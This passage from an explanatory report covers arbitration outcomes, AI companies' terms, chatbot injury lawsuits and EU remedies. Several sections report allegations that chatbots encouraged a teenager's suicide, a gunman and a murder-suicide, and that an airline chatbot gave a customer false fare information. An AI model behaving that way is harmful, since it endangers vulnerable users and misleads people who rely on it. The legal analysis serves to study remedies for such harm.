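| Arbitration | 21.4% | $36,500 | $23,548 | 362 days |
| Federal discrimination trials | 36.4% | $176,426 | $143,497 | 709 days |
| State trials, not civil rights | 57% | $85,560 | $328,008 | 723 days |

Arbitration took about half as long as court, but employees won less often and received much less. Colvin warned that the cases may not be comparable. Lawyers rarely take small claims to court, so arbitration may include more of them. The kinds of cases that settle may also differ. About 59% of the arbitrations settled, compared with 70% or more of employment lawsuits.

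Judges also reject many lawsuits before trial, so the trials in the table are a select group. Katz, Kochan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Employment Arbitration and Employment Litigation*, counted the rejected cases. Employees won 31% of arbitration hearings and 40% of federal trials in 2019 and 2020. But judges decided another 14,240 cases for employers without a trial, while arbitrators decided 323 for employers without a hearing. With these cases included, employees won 19% of arbitrations (152 of 811) and 1% of lawsuits (164 of 14,654).

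Although an arbitrators' foundation paid for this study, it found that the median winner in civil rights cases received $406,000 in court and only $39,000 in arbitration. Most cases in both places settled for unpublished sums. If employers settle with the likely award in mind, the larger awards in court should lead to larger settlements, even for the many employees who would have lost. The 1% win rate therefore makes court look worse for employees than it probably is.

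Katz and colleagues also argue that arbitration helps people whose claims are too small to interest a lawyer. Of the 152 employees who won in arbitration, 58 received less than $40,000, roughly the minimum that makes a lawsuit worth a lawyer's time. Some of them may have claimed more than they received. But a quarter of the claims in Colvin's data were for $36,000 or less, so arbitrators probably hear some people whom the courts would not.

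Comparing arbitrations with one another avoids some of these problems. In Colvin's data, employees won 31.6% of cases against employers that appeared only once and 16.9% against employers that appeared more often. This gap could be innocent, since large employers may treat staff more fairly or settle strong complaints early. But when a repeat employer had the same arbitrator in more than one case, employees won only 12.0% of those cases, compared with 18.6% of repeat employers' other cases. That would be expected if employers return to arbitrators they like, though the largest employers are also the most likely to get the same arbitrator twice by chance.

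### Two arbitration systems for faulty cars

American "lemon laws" require a manufacturer to replace a car or refund the buyer if it cannot fix a serious defect after a reasonable number of attempts. California and Vermont have similar lemon laws but apply them differently.

In California, car manufacturers pay outside organisations to arbitrate buyers' complaints, and one arbitrator decides each case. Vermont buyers can choose a similar private programme, but most take their case to a state board. The governor appoints its five members: three citizens, a car dealer and a technical expert. Talesh reports in *Institutional and Political Sources of Legislative Change* that from 1996 to 2007, buyers won a refund or a replacement in 59% of cases in Vermont's state system and 30% in California's private one.

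Part of the gap comes from the remedies available. About half of the buyers who won in California got a lesser remedy, such as another attempt at repair, which Vermont's board cannot order. A buyer whose car has already been in the garage four times may not consider another repair a win.

Arbitrators' training may matter too. Talesh based *How Dispute Resolution System Design Matters* on interviews and on sitting in on that training. California's programmes taught arbitrators to disregard buyers' emotions and rely on the facts the two sides presented. Vermont's board members had little training and asked their own questions. A passive arbitrator suits a manufacturer's representative, who knows from earlier hearings which facts count. Talesh and Alter (2020) then studied 57 hearings in the two states for *The devil is in the details* and concluded that design and training gave manufacturers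 subtle advantages in California.

Comparing two states doesn't prove that the design caused the difference in results. Talesh notes that the cases may have differed, or manufacturers may have settled more of the strong claims before a hearing in one state. But buyers also do better in the thirteen states with public programmes than in private programmes across the country.

Manufacturers helped create California's system. After the state passed a strong warranty law, they set up their own dispute programmes, and the legislature later made some of the law's benefits depend on using them. A buyer who goes straight to court can no longer rely on a legal presumption that a car with enough failed repairs is a lemon. In Vermont, consumer advocates, dealers, manufacturers and the state attorney general struck a bargain that gave buyers the state board in exchange for their right to sue. Vermont's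 buyers therefore seem to have done rather well without a court, before a panel that the manufacturers neither paid nor chose.

### What AI companies put in their terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) send most disputes with individual users to National Arbitration and Mediation, a private provider. Europeans have separate terms. A single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California, normally holds the hearing by video. Users cannot join a class action. The terms exclude OpenAI's liability for lost profits and cap its total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater.

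For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $240. If the cooking creator's platform had the same terms, she could recover none of her $18,000 in lost earnings, and a ruling in her favour might be worth $100.

The terms also include some protections. Users can still go to a small-claims court, and OpenAI will not ask them to pay its lawyers unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. The liability cap applies only as far as the law allows, and some states do not allow such caps. A court, not the arbitrator, decides whether the arbitration terms are enforceable.

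OpenAI's users can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of creating an account. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also gives users 30 days but requires an email. Very few people are likely to think about suing a chatbot company in their first month, before anything has gone wrong. Someone who does opt out of OpenAI's arbitration may still have to sue alone, because the company's ban on class actions is a separate term.

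Doe described the same $100 limit in her Senate testimony about Character.AI. Her account and the company's denial could both be true, because a company can have a cap in its contract without relying on it in a particular case. A cap can also discourage families who read the contract before finding a lawyer, even if the company never invokes it.

It is also unclear how far such terms bind children like Doe's son. OpenAI lets people use its services from age 13, with a parent's permission until 18. In October 2026 a parent filed a proposed class action arguing that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law.

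### Did the user agree?

Courts will not enforce terms that a user never accepted. Devin Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and later paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok. Rose alleges that xAI did not make clear that the subscription would renew, made it too hard to cancel, and charged $90 for three more months. Hardly anyone would arbitrate alone over that amount, so Rose sued on behalf of all subscribers in the same position.

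xAI asked the court to send the case to arbitration. Judge Noël Wise refused on October 22, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026). The link to the terms was at the very bottom of the sign-up page, well below four buttons for creating an account. Rose chose the second button and had no reason to read any further. The page did not ask users to tick a box or otherwise confirm that they accepted the terms. The judge did not decide whether xAI had misled anyone.

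Wise relied on *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case from August 2026 in which another California judge had found the same page inadequate. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, a commentary on that ruling on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the necessary changes "trivially easy to implement". Once a company adds a tick-box, its new users lose this defence even if the terms stay the same. *Arbitration Unlocked* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sent users' privacy claims against the gaming platform Roblox to arbitration after finding that they had received clear notice.

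Other defences depend on what the terms contain. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration clause of a rent-payment website because the company could change the clause at any time without telling anyone. OpenAI avoids this problem by giving users 30 days to reject changes to its arbitration terms. Judges can also reject a clause as unconscionable, meaning unfairly one-sided. A California judge found the arbitration agreement of the games company AviaGames unconscionable, according to a memorandum from the Ninth Circuit (2026), which heard the company's appeal. The judge also rejected a term that had the arbitrator decide whether the agreement was valid.

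A company cannot always enforce another company's arbitration clause, either. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft accused them of trying to avoid the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms. The judge declined to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

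### Thousands of claims at once

Lawyers have also found a way to use arbitration clauses against the companies that write them. Under many arbitration providers' rules, the company pays most of the fees. In Colvin's data, employers paid everything beyond a small filing fee in 97% of cases, and fees averaged $11,070 in cases that went to a decision. In a mass arbitration, a law firm signs up thousands of people with nearly identical claims and files each claim separately, as the contract requires. The company then owes fees on every claim.

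Suppose 5,000 of the overcharged users file, and the company must pay $1,500 in fees for each. It would spend $7.5 million to contest claims worth $1 million, so it will probably settle. Some users might get more than the $200 they lost. But the other 45,000 get nothing, whereas a class action would normally have covered them too. Companies also owe the same fees for bad claims as for good ones, so they can fairly complain that they have to pay off people who would have lost.

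The delivery company DoorDash had barred its couriers from bringing class actions. When more than 5,000 of them filed for arbitration, the company tried to resolve their claims through a class settlement, but in 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with them individually. In 2021 Amazon dropped arbitration from its customer terms after users of its Echo speakers filed about 75,000 demands.

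Other companies have kept arbitration but rewritten the rules. OpenAI's terms apply a special procedure when 25 or more people with similar claims and the same or similar lawyers file within 90 days of each other. The provider groups them into batches of up to 50, and each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. The 5,000 overcharged users would make 100 batches. If the fee for a batch were still $1,500, the company would owe $150,000 and could easily afford to fight. Batching also has a benefit for users, whose lawyers need to prove the same facts only once for every 50 clients.

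OpenAI also requires each user to spend up to 60 days trying to settle before filing, and to attend an individual settlement conference if either side requests one. For a single user, this is a reasonable chance to end the dispute cheaply. A law firm with 5,000 clients could face 5,000 conferences, though OpenAI would have to attend them too.

Courts do not enforce every procedure that the stronger party writes. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration terms of Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster. Live Nation had moved its customers' disputes to a new arbitration company, whose rules let decisions in a few test cases govern the claims of people who had no part in them.

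Mass arbitration works only for people who share a complaint with many others and can find a law firm willing to organise them. The cooking creator's case is about one video, so she would probably have to arbitrate alone.

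## How do people harmed by AI systems fare in courts and settlements?

Dozens of people have sued chatbot companies over deaths and injuries. Their losses, unlike the cooking creator's, are large enough for a lawyer to work for a share of the winnings. But none had won in court by late October 2026, and those who settled did so for undisclosed sums. The best-known payouts in AI disputes went instead to an airline passenger who had relied on a chatbot's bad advice and to authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries.

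### What a claimant has to prove

An American family can sue a chatbot company for negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. The family can also sue for strict product liability, which means showing that the product was defective, however careful the company was. Either way, the family has to prove that the carelessness or defect caused the harm.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI for both product liability and negligence in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, has seven counts, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article. The article adds that courts have typically treated software as a service,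 not a product. If they treat chatbots the same way, families will have to rely on negligence and will need to know what the company knew and did.

California has a second test for defective design that is easier for claimants. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This makes sense because the company has most of the information about both.

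Causation may be the hardest part of these cases. A teenager who died may have been unhappy before he opened the app, and the company can argue that he would have died anyway. If the user harmed someone else, the company can also blame the user. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

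A family can often find the chatbot conversations on a phone or laptop. These show what the chatbot wrote, but not why or whether a safer design was available. Those answers are in the company's test results, internal warnings and records of other users' conversations. Lawyers for seven of the claimants suing OpenAI told a California court that they expected discovery to cover terabytes of data.

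The cost of expert analysis can make a lawsuit over a chatbot unprofitable for a lawyer unless many families share it. Suppose a family has a 20% chance of winning $5 million and its lawyer would keep 40%, so the lawyer can expect to earn $400,000. If the lawyer has to pay $1.5 million to analyse the chatbot's design and $150,000 for the family's own medical evidence, the lawyer loses $1.25 million on average and will turn the case down. If 33 families share the cost of analysing the design, each case bears about $45,000 of it, and the lawyer gains about $205,000 per case on average.

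### What Garcia's settlement left behind

Garcia's October 2024 complaint claimed product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and unfair trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a service and that its output was speech protected by the US First Amendment. If Conway had agreed, Garcia could have lost without a jury hearing any evidence.

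In May 2025, Conway let most of the claims proceed and kept Google as a defendant. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, said the ruling meant that a chatbot's output is not protected speech because no human intended to express it. Conway was more cautious, saying she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, so she could still reconsider after hearing the evidence.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The judge gave Garcia and the companies 90 days to finalise their deal or reopen the case, but the final dismissal took about nine months.

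The settlement spared the family a trial it could have lost and appeals that could have lasted for years. The timing may also have helped, because Character Technologies is now bankrupt, and a family still waiting for a verdict against that company alone might have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. Conway's decision to keep Google in the case may have mattered because Google can certainly pay, but nobody outside the settlement knows what Google contributed.

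Later claimants got less out of the settlement. A trial would have tested whether a chatbot's design can be a legal cause of a suicide. An appeals court might have decided whether a chatbot is a product, and its decision would have bound the trial judges below it. Conway's ruling doesn't bind any other judge, so a California court can disagree with it.

The next family's lawyers may know what Garcia received if they also worked on Garcia's case. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center jointly brought that case, and by November 2025 they represented five other families suing Character.AI. As repeat players on the claimants' side, they can compare offers across cases, an advantage a family loses if it hires a local lawyer. Confidentiality terms may still limit how openly they can use what they know.

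Fiss would count the missing verdict as a loss to the public, and it probably was. But Garcia had no duty to the public to go to trial, and a trial might have gone badly for later plaintiffs. Some scholars would not have welcomed a win either. JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that strict liability compensates visible harms but could discourage AI systems whose less visible benefits are greater. California's second design test partly answers this objection because a company can avoid liability by proving that the benefits outweigh the risks. The test does not help, however, if juries are bad at judging benefits to people outside the courtroom.

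Before it settled, Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers, including parental controls, and then stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. The lawsuits probably contributed, though the company also faced bad press and political pressure. If they did, Garcia's decision to sue publicly protected other children more than anything in the final agreement did, as far as outsiders can tell.

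### The California cases against OpenAI

People suing OpenAI in California's state courts have coordinated their lawsuits without forming a class. Seven sets of claimants asked for one judge to handle eight similar lawsuits, and four more lawsuits joined before the ruling. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate all twelve as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 3, 2026). Each claimant keeps a separate lawsuit and can settle or go to trial alone, but one judge manages the shared evidence and legal questions.

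The claimants who asked for this argued that it would avoid duplicated work and inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported them. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing as executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

A claimant might object because Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, and during the pause nobody could ask the court to force the other side to hand over evidence. The Raines had sued about three months before the petition, so they may have had the most to lose from waiting. OpenAI already had a request for a pause on the court's calendar for February 19, but because of coordination it got one without having to argue for it.

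The group has since grown from 12 lawsuits to 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the strict liability claims. The families reply that prioritising emotional intimacy over safety was a design choice like any other. By the start of December 2026, the court had not held a trial and apparently had not set a date for one.

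A newer case shows how hard it can be for a family to reach a court. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports Habib's claim that the chatbot had convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Police examined the boy's devices, and the family heard nothing for three months. Habib eventually found Tech Justice Law, which sued on the family's behalf in October. Other bereaved families may never connect a death with a chatbot, or may not know that an American lawyer would take the case. The number of such families is unknown.

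Besides causing delay, coordination lets one judge's ruling affect every claimant. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, all 33 claimants could lose their strict liability claims. If he decides that it is a product, their claims become stronger and OpenAI has more reason to settle. Claimants who don't want to depend on one judge can try another court, within limits. Lawyers for the estate of Adams's son are pursuing a separate federal lawsuit, which OpenAI failed to stop, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

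Lawsuits against social media companies suggest what could happen in AI cases after a few trials. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Government, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to settle claims over children's safety for $18 billion (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Mnookin and Kornhauser would predict this sequence, though it does not prove that the verdicts increased the settlement. People suing OpenAI do not yet have a similar jury verdict to bargain with.

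### When a state sues instead

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

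A state suing OpenAI has several advantages over a family. It doesn't need a lawyer willing to be paid only if the case succeeds, it can litigate for years, and it never accepted OpenAI's arbitration clause. Its claim is also easier to prove in one respect, because under consumer protection law it can focus on whether OpenAI misled people, while a family has to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The state can use examples of harm to show that OpenAI's safety claims were false without proving exactly how much the chatbot contributed to each one.

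The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, but they sued separately. With Florida's suit from June, nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims. Suppose each court had a 30% chance of ruling for the state. If the rulings were independent, the chance of at least one win would be

1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%

The rulings will not really be independent, because judges will hear the same arguments and read each other's opinions. Even so, the states can survive a loss in one court in a way that the 33 Californian claimants cannot.

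Families may receive little of any money the states win. The states want civil penalties, which generally go to the government, as well as damages and court orders to change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving AI models until it can show that the models' aims match human values. An order that made ChatGPT safer for teenagers would also protect people outside the lawsuits, and families could benefit from any evidence that became public.

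OpenAI responded that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry. The states may also have limited leverage. Only eight attorneys general are suing OpenAI, seven of them Republicans, whereas 42 took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out. More states may join, as private claimants have done, but an attorney general answers to voters and can settle on terms that a bereaved family would reject.

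### An airline passenger and half a million books

Small claims over AI can go much faster when the claimant already has the evidence. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a normal ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused his claim because its actual policy did not allow refunds after travel. It offered him a $200 coupon, which he turned down.

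Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that charges low fees and expects people to represent themselves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the tribunal awarded him C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

He had to prove negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada carelessly gave him wrong information, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. A screenshot of the chat was enough to prove most of this. Nobody had to find out how the chatbot worked or whether a better one was possible, and the loss was the difference between two fares.

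Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because it did not submit the relevant part. The missing document counted against the company, which is unusual in AI disputes and very useful to claimants who have few documents of their own.

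Moffatt received about four times what Air Canada had offered him informally. This is one case, and it is famous partly because the airline's argument was so odd. Most passengers would probably have taken the coupon or given up. The tribunal could not have helped Garcia, because it hears small claims only up to $5,000. Its decisions do not bind other courts, but other companies can read the ruling, and an airline that tried the same defence again would be taking a risk.

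*Bartz v. Anthropic* was far larger and depended on combining claims. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024 over Anthropic's use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was "fair use", which needs no permission from copyright owners, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a library from pirated copies. The plaintiffs' lawyers had learned much of what they knew about that library through discovery.

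Alsup then allowed the three to represent other copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, without proof of what the owner lost. Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

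If lawyers and administrators take 20% of the fund, the $3,100 for each book falls to about $2,490, and an author who splits that evenly with a publisher gets about $1,240. This is still a good result for someone who might have struggled to prove any loss beyond the price of one copy.

Many authors get nothing. The settlement covers a book only if it has a standard identification number and its copyright was registered in the United States within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, about 14 for every covered book, but many were duplicates, so the number of excluded authors is unclear. Large publishers routinely register their books, while self-published authors and authors abroad often don't. The registration rule applies equally to everyone but works best for those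 who knew about it in advance, which is the kind of pattern Galanter described.

The registration rule reflects American law, which generally denies the fixed awards to owners who had not registered in time, so unregistered authors already had weak claims. The settlement also pays nothing for training on books that Anthropic bought and scanned, because Alsup had ruled that such training was lawful.

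Some writers expected to do better outside the class. A group including the journalist John Carreyrou sued Anthropic and five other companies, and a federal judge ruled that they must sue each company separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. They could win up to $150,000 per book, but they now have to pay for six cases instead of one.

The settlement also left the legal question open. Zaharoff (2026) notes that Alsup and another judge analysed fair use in sharply different ways in decisions from the same period, and that appeal courts will have to resolve the question. An appeal in *Bartz* could have brought an answer sooner, but the authors could also have lost their $1.5 billion.

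### Europe's new rules on evidence

A revised Product Liability Directive will give claimants in the European Union more help with the problem that makes the chatbot cases so expensive. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software and AI systems as products, so a European family would avoid the argument OpenAI is having in San Francisco over whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

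A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who can see a document. The company can also ask for disclosure from the claimant.

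The Directive also tells courts when to presume something that the claimant has not fully proved.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence when ordered to | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
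| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

Suppose a Spanish family shows a court that a chatbot encouraged their daughter to harm herself. If the court orders the developer to produce its safety tests and the developer refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. If the developer complies but the tests are too technical to settle the matter, the family can still win by showing that a defect and its link to the harm are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, which it is well placed to do if its product was safe.

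The Directive also bars companies from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person by contract, so a $100 cap on such a claim would have no effect. It covers psychological harm if the harm is medically recognised.

Nobody has tested these rules in an AI case. Families will still need money for lawyers and experts, and European courts often award much less for a death than American juries do, so fewer lawyers may be willing to risk taking these cases. A developer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The defence could become important for companies whose models behave in ways they did not expect.

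The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or lost income unrelated to such harm. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of those claims under national laws that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. A woman rejected by a hiring system because of her sex would still have had to prove that the company was at fault.

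The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Opponents had argued that it was premature, since the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive had barely come into force. The Commission was also trying to reduce the regulatory burden on European businesses. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected strongly and argued that only the largest technology companies would benefit from the withdrawal.

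The withdrawal leaves claims like the rejected applicant's to 27 sets of national rules. It probably made less difference to the cooking creator, because a platform's moderation system was unlikely to count as high-risk, so she probably could not have used the proposal to obtain its records. Her lost earnings also fall outside the revised Directive.

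## How well do content moderation appeals protect users?

If the cooking creator lived in the European Union, she could contest the suspension itself under another law, the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024. It covers removed posts, suspended accounts, posts hidden from other people's feeds, and refusals to take down content a user reported.

### From an explanation to a court

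Under Article 17, the platform must tell the creator which rule it thinks she broke, what facts it relied on and whether it used automation. An email that names a policy but not the video would probably fall short. Platforms also send these statements of reasons to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024) analysed 131 million of them from November 2023 and found compliance problematic, partly because the database gives platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose.

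Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. The platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint.

Article 21 lets a user take the dispute to an out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. Eleven such bodies existed in September 2026, and none charged users. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. Some bodies hear only certain disputes. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), for example, hears disputes over suspensions only when the platform acted because content was illegal, but platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms.

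Users can also go to court. Danny Mekić, a Dutch user of X, sued after X limited who could see his account. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act by not explaining the restriction properly. It awarded him less than €2 in damages, for the part of his paid subscription he had lost.

### Where most of the corrections happen

Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Out-of-court bodies handle far fewer cases, and reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The platforms' own reviews are the least independent, but they restore posts and accounts for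 far more people. The Commission credits the Act, but some large platforms already offered appeals, so some of these corrections would have happened without it.

Reversal rates also vary widely between services. Maynard, a blogger who compared the services' figures, lists rates of 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. SHEIN probably blocks many products by mistake and restores them on appeal. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok or be less willing to admit them, and the reversal rate doesn't show which.

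People who want something taken down seem to do worse. For *Rights Without Reach* (2025), HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported posts it considered illegal to large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and pursued complaints. According to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the European Commission by the MEP Arimont (2026), 24% of HateAid's internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Even after HateAid had tried every remedy, platforms had removed only 57% of the posts. HateAid chose the posts, and the platforms may have disagreed that some of them were illegal.

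An appeal can fail because of how the form is designed. In October 2025, the European Commission objected that Meta's users could not attach documents, for instance to prove that a Facebook page belonged to them. On November 30, 2026, it made Meta's promises to change this legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Within four months, Meta must give users a text box and let them attach up to three files. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that this will solve the problem of wrongful suspensions, since Meta apparently automates much of its complaint handling too. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documents online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will look at the files.

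### Decisions without the evidence

The best figures on out-of-court appeals come from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that began work in November 2024. It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). In the year to March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and found about 12,400 of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average, and users won 88% of them.

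Most of those wins were default decisions. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may rule in the user's favour without seeing it. Defaults made up 72% of all decisions. In the roughly 2,900 cases where the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

| What the user wanted | Decisions | Decided on the content | Platform overturned, where the centre saw the content |
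|---|---|---|---|
| Their own post restored | nearly 1,800 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Someone else's post removed | over 3,200 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Their suspended account restored | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Suspended users fare worst. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. The cooking creator would therefore almost certainly get a default decision, and she would have lost $6,500 by the 65th day.

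If a platform did not contest a creator's case, a decision in her favor would resemble the default judgments that American debt collectors win, except that the individual would have won against the company. A debt collector can use its judgment to take someone's wages, but the creator could only wait for the platform to act on the decision.

A default decision also gives the platform a fair reason not to act, because nobody has found that it made a mistake. In the few suspensions the centre examined, it sided with the platform about two-thirds of the time. If those cases were typical, most people who won by default had been rightly suspended. The cases may not be typical, since a platform might mainly send evidence when it is confident of winning.

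### Winning without getting the account back

User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, tracks what happens after its decisions. It found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of completed cases, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software. They therefore have an interest in platforms taking this system seriously, although their figures do not make it look good.

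User Rights measures success in two ways. The first is its implementation rate, the share of cases in which the content ended up as User Rights recommended. This was about 90% at TikTok and 13% at Meta. It includes cases where the platform corrected itself early and cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. The second measure is how often users got what they asked for, which was 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

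A high win rate for users can be a sign that a platform isn't cooperating. Suppose that 100 suspended users take each of two platforms to an out-of-court body, and that half of each group deserved their suspensions. Platform A sends no evidence, so the body decides all 100 cases for the users, but A restores only seven accounts. Platform B restores 35 accounts as soon as the body contacts it and sends evidence for the other 65. The body finds that 15 of those suspensions were mistakes, and B restores those accounts too. Users win 100% of the decisions against A and 23% of those against B, but B gives 50 people their accounts back.

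Getting her account back on the 65th day would save the creator about $11,500 of the $18,000 she stands to lose. The procedure would be worth about $7,900 to her on average at TikTok's 69% rate and about $800 at Meta's 7%. Those rates cover every kind of dispute, and the rate for suspensions may be lower.

Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate how often platforms carry out its decisions, because they don't consistently report back. Platforms have acted in some cases. TikTok removed a strike from a Romanian user's account, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude about three months after the photographer complained. By August 2025, the centre had made about 1,500 decisions and Meta had carried out roughly 100 reversals, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025).

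### The user chooses and the platform pays

The idea behind Article 21 came partly from a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and platforms' decisions became more accurate after the researchers added an outside body that could overrule them with binding decisions. Complainants paid a nontrivial fee. If a complaint succeeded, the platform refunded the fee and paid the body.

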